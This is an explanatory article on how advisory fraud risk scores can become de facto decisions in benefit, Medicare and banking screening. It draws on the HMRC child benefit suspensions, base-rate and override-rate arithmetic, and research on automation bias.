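# Human review in automated fraud screening: when an advisory risk score becomes the decision

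## How does fraud screening work, and where does a person come in?

Fraud screening means checking payments, claims, applications and accounts for signs of deliberate deception, preferably before any money has gone out. Banks screen card payments and transfers, insurers and health programmes screen bills, and welfare agencies screen requests for benefits. Large organisations commonly use a statistical model to do the first sorting. The model compares each case with past ones and produces a risk score, which estimates how likely the case is to be fraudulent. High-scoring cases go to a reviewer, such as a bank analyst, a caseworker or an investigator. Most organisations say that the score is advice and the reviewer decides. Whether that is accurate matters a good deal to anyone the model has wrongly flagged.

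### From request to decision

A person in Britain who has just claimed Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, can ask for an advance if she cannot wait for the first payment. In 2024/25 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion, or roughly £570 each. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's public description of its screening tool, sets out what happens to her request.

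The benefit system passes the data in her claim to the model in real time. The department trained the model on the outcomes of earlier advances, and it estimates the probability that the request is fraudulent. Requests that score above a threshold are flagged as high risk and join an official's queue. The official looks at the available information and approves or declines each request before any money is paid. The department mixes randomly chosen control cases into the queue, and does not tell the official the score or that a model picked the case. If the official declines her request, she can appeal or ask again, and her claim to Universal Credit itself stays open.

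If her request falls below the threshold, and no other fraud control picks it out, the system pays. The department states that there is no automated decision-making here and that a person makes every payment decision. Yet the same document compares the delay on flagged requests with the timing of requests "approved automatically". The two statements fit together only if an automatic yes does not count as a decision. (European data protection law has its own test for what counts.)

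Most screening systems approve automatically and have a person review the refusals. This is reasonable, since few people object to prompt payment, but it means that the reviewer can correct wrong flags and not missed frauds, which are approved without review. Even a wrong flag may go uncorrected because of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output without enough checking.

The process is longer in Medicare, the US federal health programme for older and disabled people. GAO's *Medicare* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, describes it. The models score the clinic or supplier that sends the bills and generally do not judge single claims. They look for sudden spikes in billing, providers who bill unlike their peers, or one provider who claims more than 24 hours of care in a day. A suspicious pattern becomes a lead. Contractors sort the leads, open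 a case where they suspect fraud, and then interview patients, visit premises and read medical records. They can recommend action to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge. CMS officials say they have no authority to deny an individual claim based on data analytics alone.

Card payments leave no time for any of this. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) describes an arrangement with two thresholds, in which the system approves anything that scores below the lower one, blocks anything that scores above the upper one, and sends the rest to an analyst. Some stops need no fresh assessment. In Realtid's *Bankerna stänger konton i rekordfart*, a Swedish business news report, ICA Banken explains that it stops a transaction at once if it suspects unauthorised use, and that after it has blocked a merchant, its system automatically declines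 every later purchase there.

That merchant block is an example of full automation, in which the system acts and no person considers the case. In an advisory-only design, the model may select or recommend, but only a person may refuse, block or accuse. CMS uses a similar design for providers who apply to join its programmes. According to ExecutiveGov's *Kim Brandt*, an algorithm marks risky applicants for internal monitoring but does not bar them. Under human supervision of an automated process, the system decides individual cases while staff watch the results, adjust the settings and step in where something looks wrong.

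British financial regulators have called systems "semi-autonomous" if they make a range of decisions alone but involve people in critical or ambiguous ones. Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of firms, found that 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, 24% of those were semi-autonomous, and only 2% of uses were fully autonomous. The regulators' 2026 repeat of the survey also covered AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that most agents make recommendations and people decide, and that 2% of respondents had given agents broad autonomy. Both surveys cover AI of every kind, not just fraud screening, and record what firms say about their own designs.

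One system can fall under more than one of these headings. The DWP's system is advisory-only for refusals and fully automatic for most approvals, so whether it counts as automated depends on the outcome.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims, 1% of them fraudulent. Its model flags 60% of the fraudulent claims and 2% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
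|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,580 | 97,420 | 100,000 |

The 1,980 honest claims in the queue are false positives, and the 400 frauds outside it are false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent, here 600 out of 2,580, or 23%. More than three quarters of the people the reviewers deal with have therefore done nothing wrong, even though the model flags only 2% of honest claims. Precision is low because the base rate, the share of all claims that are fraudulent, is only 1%. Flagging 2% of 99,000 honest claims produces more flags than catching 60% of 1,000 fraudulent ones. The same model would have a precision of 61% if the base rate were 5%, and 3% if it were 0.1%.

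The score is still useful for choosing which claims to review. A reviewer would find one fraud in every hundred claims opened at random, but finds 23 in every hundred flagged claims. However, a flag is not accurate enough to justify refusing a claim unread. If the agency refused every flagged claim this way, 77% of its refusals would be wrong, whereas only 0.4% of its automatic approvals are (400 out of 97,420). Deng therefore gives refusals and approvals separate error limits, and has the organisation set each one.

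The choice of threshold trades one error for the other. A lower threshold catches some of the 400 missed frauds but also flags more honest people. Russian banks made a comparable change when they widened their criteria for suspicious transactions. Holod's *Миллионам россиян заблокировали счета или карты с начала года* (2026), a news report citing the newspaper Kommersant, says that two to three million cards and accounts were blocked as a result in less than three weeks of January 2026. The year before, the banks had blocked about 330,000 transactions a month. The size of the increase can't be calculated from these figures because one counts cards and accounts and the other counts transactions. But a lawyer quoted in the report inferred that systems tuned to let nothing suspicious through will make many mistakes.

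Organisations seldom publish their precision, but CMS has come close. ExecutiveGov's *Brandt* reports that the agency later removed about 67% of the newly enrolled providers its algorithm had flagged. That is far better than 23%, though CMS removed them for non-compliance, which need not be fraud. The DWP says only that its model is about three times as effective as a random sample at finding risky requests. It also estimates fraud and error in advances at between nothing and £60 million, at most 7.5% of the money. If the share of bad requests were similar (a guess, since money and cases need not match), three times that share would still leave most flagged claimants honest.

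The base rate of fraud is often unknown. GAO says that no reliable estimate of Medicare fraud exists. The rate of improper payments is often used instead. KFF, a health policy research organisation, puts that rate at 7.3% of traditional Medicare spending in 2026 in *Medicare Program Integrity*, but warns that it includes missing paperwork and other administrative errors.

A deeper difficulty is that proof of fraud arrives late, through disputes and investigations, and the organisation's own actions determine which proof it gets. A payment that the bank blocked, for example, cannot become a disputed payment. Deng shows that without some assumption about how fraud changes over time, no past record can guarantee today's error rate, because two worlds could have identical records even though every current automated action is right in one and wrong in the other. He proposes auditing a random share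 of the cases that the system would otherwise settle alone, which takes up reviewers' time. In his simulations on three public data sets, the evidence justified automating 67% to 84% of events, but the remaining reviews and the audits together still covered 24% to 46% of all events.

### What the flag costs an honest person

The harm from a false positive depends on what the organisation does with it. The mildest action is delay. Flagged claimants whom a DWP official then approves wait a median of one day longer than those whom the system pays automatically. This delay harms someone without money for food, but it ends by itself.

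A request for documents is a greater burden, and it affects some people more than others. The US office that runs federal student aid lets flagged applicants prove their identity with additional credentials and works with colleges to vouch for real students, as its acting chief operating officer explains in MeriTalk's *CMS and Student Aid Officials Detail Efforts to Stop Fraud Before Payment*. This is a nuisance for most applicants, but it amounts to a refusal for anyone who cannot produce the papers. When CMS puts a Medicare provider under prepayment review, it withholds payment until its clinicians and coders have read the medical records. If the records do not arrive in time, the system denies the claims automatically, so a provider can lose payment because of a suspicion and a missed deadline, without anyone having judged the claims.

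An outright refusal denies a person the money at issue. The claimant who asked for an advance goes without a few hundred pounds when she needs it, though she has the right to ask again.

Closing or freezing an account does more damage, because it takes away the means of paying and being paid. In the Russian case, many customers did not know why their bank had blocked them, which made it harder to get the block lifted, and some could not pay for ordinary purchases on online marketplaces. Medicare's counterparts are payment suspension, which is temporary, and revocation, which ends a provider's right to bill. *Crushing Fraud*, CMS's report for 2025, lists 7,701 providers under investigation, 537 suspensions and 5,586 revocations, with $5.7 billion on hold at the end of the year. A small clinic may not survive a long suspension, even if it is later cleared. *Medicare's new approach to halting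 fraud is paying off* (2026), a Los Angeles Times opinion piece from inside CMS, reports that the agency suspended 808 home health and hospice providers and that investigations upheld 80% of the suspensions that providers challenged. The piece presents this as a success, but it also means that one in five challenges succeeded after payments had already stopped.

An accusation of fraud can affect a person's dealings with other institutions long after any payment is settled, and it may lead to court. Law enforcement accepted 372 referrals from CMS in 2025. Since December 2025, CMS has also told private insurers and state programmes that cover patients' share of the bill which providers it has suspended, although it says they may not refuse payment on that ground alone. When an organisation recovers money, it demands back what it has already paid, so an innocent person owes money that was rightly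 hers and that she has probably spent.

In the example of 100,000 claims, the same 1,980 people are false positives whatever the agency does with the flags. A precision of 23% may be tolerable if the worst that happens to them is a day's wait. It would be indefensible as a basis for accusations, and whether those people were wrongly accused would then depend entirely on the reviewer.

### Why organisations use scores, and why they keep a person

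The first reason for using scores is the volume of claims. Jeneen Iwugo, who heads CMS's anti-fraud centre, said in May 2026 that her staff of roughly 500 is responsible for 4 to 5 million claims a day, and that the centre runs about 250 models daily to decide where to look (FedScoop, *With AI assist, CMS has ‘longer leash’ to fight fraud now*). By November, another official put the number of models at more than 300. If all 500 staff did nothing but review claims, each would have about three seconds per claim. CMS reads the medical records for fewer than 1% of claims.

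Speed is the second. Guidehouse's *How CMS is using AI to stop healthcare fraud*, a consultancy's write-up of a talk by Iwugo, mentions a 14-day window for paying electronic claims, and some schemes can be carried out within that time. In 2023 and 2024, 15 suppliers allegedly billed Medicare for more than $4 billion in urinary catheters that no patient received. CMS says early detection let it stop over 99% of the payments.

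Scores can also spare honest people trouble. Before the DWP had its model and other data-driven controls, every Universal Credit claimant had to attend a face-to-face appointment to get an advance.

The savings that agencies quote are easy to misread. CMS puts its total for fiscal year 2025 at about $42 billion, but that covers all its work on payment accuracy, including automatic denials under ordinary billing rules. GAO gives a narrower figure of $11.9 billion in potentially fraudulent payments prevented from 2022 to 2024, of which about $2.1 billion came from cases linked to the central scoring system. CMS counts a case as linked even if the score contributed little to the investigation, but the $2.1 billion leaves out leads that came only from the contractors' own models.

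The best argument for human review is that the data do not show whether a claim is proper. Many improper claims come to light only when a clinician reads the patient's records and judges whether the treatment was necessary. A jump in billing may come from fraud or a bad flu season. Sarah Harvey of GAO, who spoke at the same event as Iwugo, called a human check crucial because staff must consider the full context before they stop a payment. The private insurers GAO interviewed also use analytics to open investigations and support payment holds, not to deny claims immediately.

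But people can step in early or late in the process, and CMS now has them step in earlier. Iwugo says that the agency used to act only when it was "absolutely sure", after talking to patients and requesting records, and by then the money was gone. Since March 2025 a group of lawyers, analysts and investigators, known as the fraud war room, has met to review the highest-risk cases and decide at once which payments to stop. Iwugo concedes that the meetings were hard on staff at first, since a wrong suspension can seriously disrupt a legitimate provider. In 2025 the group's work led to the suspension of 249 providers, and CMS later revoked the billing rights of 127 of them. Its annual report gives no outcome for the other 122. People made all of these decisions, but largely from the pattern in the billing data, before the interviews and medical records that used to come first.

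## How can an advisory score settle a case that a person formally decides?

An advisory score is the de facto decision if an official refuses a claim with a high score but would have decided differently if the score had been low and he had known the same things about the claim. This can be true of every refusal the official signs, even if he isn't lazy and nobody has delegated the decision to the model.

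### What the reviewer adds

The evidence here includes anything the reviewer found because the score prompted him to look. Suppose a claim scores high because the claimant changed her bank details the day before. The reviewer asks the bank, learns that the account belongs to someone else, and refuses the claim. He would never have asked if the score had been low, but anyone who knew whose account it was would refuse the claim whatever its score. The score's influence is legitimate because it led him to evidence that he then checked.

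A reviewer sees a high risk score, notices that the customer's bank details have changed, and refuses the case without asking anyone about the change. He may feel that he has confirmed the score, but the model had already used the change to calculate it, so he has counted one fact twice. Had the score been low, he would have assumed that the customer had opened a new account. The score determined how he interpreted the change, and so replaced his own judgement.

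A risk score is evidence, and a sensible reviewer should give it some weight. In the example of 100,000 claims, the model flagged 60% of fraudulent claims and 2% of honest ones. A flag is therefore 30 times as common among fraudulent claims, and it raises the odds of fraud from 1:99 to about 1:3.3. If the agency refuses a claim only when it is 90% sure of fraud, it needs odds of 9:1. To reach them, the reviewer must find further evidence that the model did not use and that is also about 30 times as common among fraudulent claims as among honest ones. A reviewer who finds it is right to refuse the claim, but would also be right to pay an unflagged claim with the same evidence. Only 400 of the 97,420 unflagged claims are fraudulent, so the evidence would raise the odds of fraud there to no more than about 1:8. The score can therefore determine whether a claim is paid even when the reviewer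 weighs the evidence correctly.

The test therefore also needs to ask whether the outcome would have changed with the same score and different evidence. For this reviewer it would have, because he would have paid if he had found nothing. The reviewer who merely noticed the bank details would have made the same decision, because he never looked for anything that could have changed his mind. A score has replaced the reviewer when the outcome changes with the score but not with the evidence. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025), a general framework without data, asks reviewers to treat a model's outputs as tools and not to defer to them. An organisation could use the two questions to check whether reviewers do this, for instance by giving comparable reviewers the same files with different scores attached. Without such a trial, it has to judge from how the process works.

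### Who gets examined

The DWP hides its score from the officials who decide on advances, so the score can't sway them as they decide. But it has already determined which requests they see.

If two claimants have the same gap in their papers and the model flags only one, a reviewer finds the gap and refuses her claim, while the system pays the other. Any targeted check works like this, including an ordinary tax audit, and examining everybody is not obviously better. But selection can hide how harsh the examination is. If one honest claimant in five fails it, 396 of the 1,980 honest people in the example's queue lose their money. The agency can keep using this examination because only 2% of honest claimants face it. If it examined all 99,000 the same way, 19,800 would lose their money, and the agency would surely abandon the examination within days.

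### Stopping the payment first

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, also pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents who move abroad generally lose the right to it, and many don't tell HMRC they have left. In 2025 HMRC tried to find them with travel records. It used a data match rather than a risk score, so the result was a yes or no, but a match served as a flag. The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, describes the sequence in *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

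HMRC began with a pilot in 2024, sending the Home Office, the interior ministry, the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants. The Home Office returned those who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks, but warned that the data alone could not establish residence. Airlines submit passenger details before departure, so a cancelled trip can look like a completed one. Experienced HMRC staff therefore first searched payroll tax records for signs that a parent was still working in Britain, which removed 527 of the 4,183 matches. HMRC opened enquiries into the other 3,656, suspended each payment at once, and eventually judged 61% of those claimants ineligible.

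At a workshop in May 2025, staff moved the payroll check to the end of the process. HMRC had planned to use experienced compliance officers, but they were not available in time, and it judged the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. The period of travel HMRC examined also grew from twelve months to five years. Nobody had planned this change, and HMRC noticed it only after it had started. Between August and October, HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 families.

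HMRC maintains that it did not automate any of this, since a member of staff suspended each payment by hand. But that person had only the match and checks that the claimant had not died, was not a government employee posted abroad, still received the benefit and was not already under enquiry. None of these checks bears on whether an ordinary parent had left the country. The match therefore decided the suspension, because without it she would have kept her money, and evidence in her favour could not have prevented the suspension when nobody looked for any until afterwards.

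The match was wrong more often than right. HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), told Parliament in a letter that by 27 July 2026 HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 of the families as eligible and found about 9,300, or 39%, ineligible, with some 100 cases still open. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes one family who never boarded because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. Matches were least accurate in Northern Ireland, where people often fly out of Belfast, return through Dublin and drive home across a border where crossings are not recorded. Of the 826 families under enquiry there, 744 were eligible, so a match was right only one time in ten.

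An early ministerial answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit*, said the payroll check had been "inadvertently omitted" and that, on the pilot's evidence, most of the suspensions were probably correct. The responsible Treasury minister, Tomlinson (2026), in *Child Benefit*, later said the check had been removed, which fits the auditors' account better. The prediction about the suspensions failed partly because the pilot's 61% applied only to matches left after the payroll check. When HMRC later ran a simpler version of that check, it cleared 5,327 families. About half of the remaining cases that HMRC had settled by April 2026 were ineligible, closer to the pilot's figure but still below it.

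HMRC backdated the payments it restored, but eligible families had to wait for them. HMRC had finished 76% of the enquiries into eligible families by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, which left roughly a thousand families still waiting. It could not tell the auditors how long it took on average to restore a payment.

### Who has to prove what

The suspension letter gave parents a month to prove that they lived in Britain. HMRC asked for return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a summary from the family doctor. Parents who had travelled to the EU or its close neighbours received a 14-page form with 73 questions, which HMRC had not tested. HMRC believes that most of the parents received this form. It ended the benefit of any parent who did not reply.

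What a reviewer has to do depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the agency must prove fraud, a reviewer who finds no evidence has to pay, but if the claimant must prove innocence, the reviewer can refuse payment based only on the flag and the claimant's failure to reply. The Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records HMRC's chief executive saying at a January 2026 hearing that claimants who had answered neither calls nor letters were "deemed to have left the country". Many of them probably had, but people also fail to answer because they are ill or overwhelmed, or because the letter went astray. Another senior HMRC official said at the same hearing that the travel data should only start an inquiry and should not determine whether anyone was eligible, though it came very close to doing so for parents who did not reply.

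Marks's monthly figures suggest how much depended on whether parents replied. HMRC had found about 1,000 families ineligible by the end of December and 9,600 by the end of February. The extended deadline for replies passed between those dates. The totals do not separate parents whom HMRC showed to be living abroad from parents who never answered. The number has since fallen to 9,300, as people asked HMRC to reconsider and sent more evidence.

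The standard of proof also affected the result. In late October HMRC began to let parents confirm their eligibility by telephone, without documents. It eventually found 38% of the matches it investigated ineligible, compared with 54% in the pilot, and attributes the difference to the telephone calls. The National Audit Office agrees that the calls probably lowered the standard of proof, though the other changes make the comparison uncertain. Some people who had moved abroad may have passed the check by telephone, and some eligible parents in the pilot may have lost their benefit because they could not produce the documents.

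When HMRC resumed in March 2026, it restored the payroll check at the start and gave parents at least a month to reply before stopping payments. Parents who do not reply by then still lose the benefit. Of about 650 new cases closed by late July, almost half were ineligible. That share may well rise, because the ineligible cases took longest to close the first time.

### Ten minutes a flag

A reviewer can correct a score only if he has time to find information that the model did not have. In the example, reviewing 2,580 flags at ten minutes each takes 430 hours, or more than eleven weeks of one person's work. If the agency has three reviewers and wants to clear the queue in a week, each flag gets about two and a half minutes. That is long enough to read the screen, which mostly shows data the model has already used, but not to telephone an employer and wait for an answer. The score can then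 settle the case even if the reviewer does not defer to it, because he has nothing to weigh against it.

Lowering the threshold makes this worse in two ways. If the agency doubles the number of flags without adding staff, reviewers have half as much time for each one. The extra flags also have lower scores, so they are more often wrong. Deng warns that a permissive threshold can overwhelm investigators.

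HMRC lacked skilled staff more than it lacked time. The payroll records were the independent evidence because they came from employers rather than airlines. They leave out the self-employed and prove little about a company director, so reading them took judgement. HMRC dropped the payroll check when it lost the staff who had that judgement.

### Which mistake gets a reviewer into trouble

More time does not help a reviewer who has reason to refuse anyway. The queue contains 3.3 honest claims for every fraudulent one. Suppose the reviewer expects a reprimand for clearing a fraudulent claim and something milder for refusing an honest one. If the reprimand is more than 3.3 times as unpleasant for him as the milder consequence, refusing a flagged claim unread is safer for him than clearing it unread. If wrong refusals bring him no trouble at all, his safest choice is to refuse whenever he has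 the slightest doubt, even if only 3% of the flags are correct.

Even without a formal rule, an agency can make it riskier for a reviewer to clear a claim than to refuse it. If a reviewer clears a fraudulent claim, it may later be traced to them, whereas a wrong refusal comes to light only if the claimant appeals. What managers measure matters too. HMRC tracked how many claims were ineligible and how much money it had saved, but set no targets for how claimants fared. It learned of the problems mainly from phone calls, which rose from 403 in the week of 22 September to 3,205 in the week of 27 October. The problems were apparent by mid-October, yet HMRC opened 5,240 enquiries in the week of 20 October, more than in any other week.

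By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people for wrong suspensions, against estimated savings of £60 million. The wrong suspensions also created extra work for its staff and reduced public trust. HMRC could see its savings weekly but saw its mistakes only when people complained. None of this shows that any individual official feared punishment for clearing a case.

### What an override rate can show

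Organisations often cite the override rate, the share of flags that reviewers overturn, to prove that their reviewers think for themselves. The same 2,580 flags, of which 600 are fraudulent, show that this rate is weak evidence of independent judgement.

| Reviewer | Override rate | Honest people refused | Frauds stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 77% | 0 | 600 |
| Clears 80% of honest claims, upholds 90% of frauds | 64% | 396 | 540 |
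| Clears 64% at random, unread | 64% | about 718 | about 218 |
| Clears 5%, all of them honest | 5% | 1,851 | 600 |

A high override rate does not prove that review is careful. A perfect reviewer would disagree with the model on more than three quarters of the flags. A competent but fallible reviewer, who disagrees on 64%, still refuses 396 honest people, or 42% of everyone he refuses. A reviewer who overrides the same share at random refuses nearly twice as many honest people and misses most of the frauds.

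A low rate can be much more damning. The reviewer who overrides 5% clears 129 claims. Even if every one of them is honest, he refuses the other 1,851 honest people, and if he clears any frauds by mistake he refuses more. In general:

wrong refusals ≥ flags × (1 − precision − override rate)

With a precision of 23% and an override rate of 5%, at least 72% of all flags end in a wrong refusal, however conscientious the reviewer seems. If the precision were 95%, a perfect reviewer would override exactly 5% of flags. An override rate therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the precision, and a low rate is consistent with good review only when the precision is high. Even then, the rate alone isn't enough to show that the review was good, because the reviewer may have cleared the wrong 5%.

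The child benefit case shows a different weakness of override rates, which record how a case ended but not what happened while it was open. HMRC eventually cleared 61% of the families whose cases it closed, which could suggest vigorous, independent review, but all of those families had already lost the payment for a time. HMRC also had trouble counting the eligible families. In January its chief executive told the Treasury Committee that 17,048 families had proved eligible by the end of December. HMRC then found recording errors, as Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026) summarises, and the corrected figure for that month is about 12,800.

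### When past decisions train the next model

To judge reviewers by their override rate, an agency needs to know the precision, and the obvious source is the record of the reviewers' decisions. If the agency counts every refusal as a confirmed fraud, the reviewer who overrides 5% is credited with confirming 2,451 frauds out of 2,580 flags, and the precision appears to be 95% when it is really 23%. Precision calculated this way always equals 100% minus the override rate, so reviewers appear to have made no mistakes whatever they decide.

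The damage grows if the agency retrains the model on the same record. Of the 2,451 claims now labelled fraudulent, 1,851 are honest. The new model will give high scores to similar claims, reviewers who defer will refuse those too, and their refusals will become the next set of labels. Most of the 400 frauds that the old model missed go into the record as honest claims unless something later exposes them. The model becomes better at predicting what reviewers do with its flags, but not necessarily at finding fraud.

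HMRC's reasoning was also slightly circular, although its exercise did not involve retraining. According to the auditors, the high share of ineligible claims in the pilot confirmed HMRC's view that it should suspend payments immediately. But HMRC had ended the benefit of parents in the pilot who did not respond, which helped produce the high share that was then used to justify the suspensions.

Random audits like those Deng proposes remove part of this circularity, because neither the score nor a reviewer's suspicion affects which outcomes the agency learns. But his guarantee assumes that the auditor's label is correct. If the auditor also sees the score and defers to it 95% of the time, the measured error rate among refusals will be about 5%. An agency with a 10% limit could then pass the statistical test after enough audits and let the system refuse the whole queue by itself, even though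 77% of those refusals would be wrong.

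## Why do reviewers follow risk scores, and when do they resist?

A reviewer who has ten minutes per flag and fears a reprimand has good reason to follow a risk score. But people also follow automated advice when they have time, have nothing to fear, and can see evidence against it. This is automation bias, which *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes as over-reliance on a system "even in the face of contradictory information".

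Relying too heavily on a risk score leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a reviewer acts on wrong advice, such as by refusing an honest claim because the model flagged it. In an omission error, a reviewer misses something because the system did not flag it. This could be a fraudulent claim with a low score, but reviewers rarely see those because most systems pay unflagged claims without human review. Omission errors can also happen within a flagged file. If the screen highlights a change of bank details, the reviewer may overlook the letter from the bank that explains it.

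Automation bias is easy to confuse with other tendencies that can produce the same decision, but an experimenter can tell them apart by changing one thing at a time.

| Tendency | What the reviewer does | What an experimenter can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Follows a system despite contrary evidence, or misses what it did not point out | Whether there is a system, and whether it is right |
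| Anchoring | Starts from a number and adjusts too little | The number, with the same file |
| Algorithm aversion | Ignores a system after seeing it make mistakes, though he would forgive a person the same ones | Whether he has seen it fail, and whether the adviser is a person |
| Selective adherence | Follows advice more readily when it fits a stereotype | The claimant's background, with the same advice |

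A reviewer can show several of these at once. He may distrust the model and still start from its number.

### Students and pilots who obeyed a faulty computer

The best-known experiment on automation bias comes from aviation. Psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues published it in 1999, and her report to NASA describes the method (Skitka, in *Automation*). Eighty students flew a simple simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges, and they had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

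Students with the aid missed 41% of the six unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without it. Those with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, even though their instruments contradicted every one. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Yet the aid improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for the others, because it was right far more often than it was wrong. A system can therefore cause automation bias and still be useful. The harm falls on the cases it gets wrong, which in fraud screening include the honest people it flags. The balance of benefit and harm is also much worse in fraud screening, because a flag with a precision of 23% is usually wrong. If reviewers in the example of 100,000 claims followed 65% of the wrong flags, they would refuse 1,287 honest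 people. That rate comes from students in a simulator and is unlikely to carry over exactly, but a far lower one would still do serious harm.

The students followed the aid even though they underestimated its reliability, which they put at about 82% when it was actually 94%. A reviewer who readily agrees that the model makes mistakes may therefore still fail to notice one.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Virtually all of them shut down an engine in response to the false message alone. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire. In a study by other researchers, 75% of crews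 with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of those with paper checklists.

### Why people stop checking

Skitka's first explanation, as Aviation Today reports it, is that people use the computer to avoid the effort of checking. This is plausible, but her own experiment only partly supports it. Students with the aid said they tried just as hard as those without it and found the task just as difficult. They also steered no better, so if the aid saved them any attention, they didn't use it for steering.

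Reviewers may also follow scores because people do less and feel less responsible for the result when they share a task, and they may treat a computer as one of the team. In fraud screening, the developers may tolerate false positives because a reviewer will check every flag, while the reviewer may sign a doubtful refusal because the developers tested the model and the claimant can appeal. People also tend to obey authority, and a computer can have authority if it seems to know more than they do.

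Reviewers also follow scores because errors are rare. Someone who checks a system that is nearly always right keeps finding that the check was unnecessary, and eventually stops checking. In the example, this applies to the claims the model does not flag, only 0.4% of which are fraudulent. An official who opened a hundred of them at random would have about a two-in-three chance of finding no fraud.

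However, 77% of flags are wrong. Reviewers who found out whether each flag was right would soon stop trusting the model, and might start clearing flags without reading them. But if the honest claimants they refuse don't appeal, reviewers may never learn of the model's errors and so believe they are rare.

A reviewer can also go wrong after he has found the evidence. Skitka distinguishes people who never look for other information from people who notice it but discount it in favour of automated information. The first kind of reviewer refuses the claim without opening the bank's letter, while the second reads the letter and decides it is probably forged because the score is high. An inspector would have more trouble catching the second reviewer, because the file shows that he considered the evidence.

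### How a number pulls a judgement towards it

Anchoring does not require trust in a machine. In a 2006 experiment, judges rolled a pair of rigged dice and then sentenced an imaginary shoplifter. Those who rolled a high number gave eight months on average, and those who rolled a low one gave five, though none of them can have thought the roll was relevant to the case.

A risk score is much more informative than a random number, so it should influence people's judgements. It becomes a problem if it influences them just as readily when it is wrong. Two experiments tested this with COMPAS, a commercial tool that many American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In the first, 225 online workers read short profiles of the same 40 real defendants and predicted who would reoffend within two years. Workers who saw no score were right 54% of the time and those who saw the COMPAS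 score 51%, a difference that could easily be chance. COMPAS itself was right 65% of the time. A written warning about possible racial bias made no significant difference either.

The second experiment showed that the scores did influence the workers. The researchers lowered each score by three points for one group and raised it by three for another, within the limits of the 0-to-10 scale. The first group's own risk ratings averaged 3.9 and the second group's averaged 6.0. The scores shown to the two groups differed by at most six points, so the 2.1-point gap in ratings was at least a third of the gap in scores.

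Accuracy was a poor measure of the score's influence. A score can correct some of a person's mistakes and cause others, so the total can stay the same while the mistakes harm different people. An agency that sees no change in its overall error rate after introducing a score therefore can't conclude that its reviewers are ignoring it. However, the participants were lay people who were paid a few dollars and had only a paragraph about each defendant. A fraud reviewer who can telephone a bank has more evidence to weigh against the score.

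Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, measured the pull directly. They asked 554 online participants, also lay people, to estimate how likely defendants were to be arrested again or miss their court date if released before trial. Each participant judged 25 defendants, and roughly half of the participants also saw the prediction of a model that the researchers had built to resemble those in American courts. Because both groups judged defendants from the same pool of 500, the researchers could calculate the score's influence on the estimates for each one:

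influence = (average estimate with score − average estimate without score) ÷ (score − average estimate without score)

An influence of 0 means people disregarded the score, and 1 means they adopted it. The average was 0.61. If people would have put a defendant's risk at 30% without the score, and the score was 50%, an influence of 0.61 would bring their estimate to about 42%.

This helped them somewhat. Without the score, participants gave a risk of at least 50% to 17.7% of the defendants who in fact stayed out of trouble. With it, the share fell to 14.8%, but the model's own share was 10.1%. Participants would have done better to copy the score, but they were in no position to know this. Their ratings of the model's accuracy bore no relation to how accurate it had been on the defendants they saw, and the more confident they were in their own predictions, the worse those predictions tended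 to be. They did have a fair sense of how much the score had influenced them. Reviewers may likewise be aware that they rely on a score but unable to judge whether they should.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

In Green and Chen's experiment, a score higher than people's unaided estimate had more influence on judgements of black defendants (0.68) than of white defendants (0.54). A lower score had almost the same influence for both groups. Participants also gave estimates above the score for 30% of black defendants, compared with 22% of white defendants. The model did not use race, but the profiles mentioned it.

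Criminal records were also part of the explanation. Participants were more likely to go above the score for defendants with more previous arrests and convictions, and the black defendants in the sample had more of these on average. The model had already counted these, so the participants were counting them again, like the reviewer with the changed bank details. The score's effect on estimates differed only modestly by race. Where the score was higher than estimates made without it, it raised estimates by about 7.5 percentage points for black defendants and 6.3 for white ones, and whether that gap is statistically significant depends on how the researchers count the predictions.

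A set of experiments published in 2023 tested directly for selective adherence in public-sector decisions about teachers. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that other evidence in the file contradicted. Some were told the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. They followed the algorithm no more than the expert, which showed no automation bias. When the researchers varied the teachers' ethnic background, participants tended to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The source of the prediction again made no significant difference. The researchers then repeated the design with Dutch civil servants, soon after a national scandal over discriminatory checks on childcare benefits, and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. The scandal may have made the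 officials more cautious.

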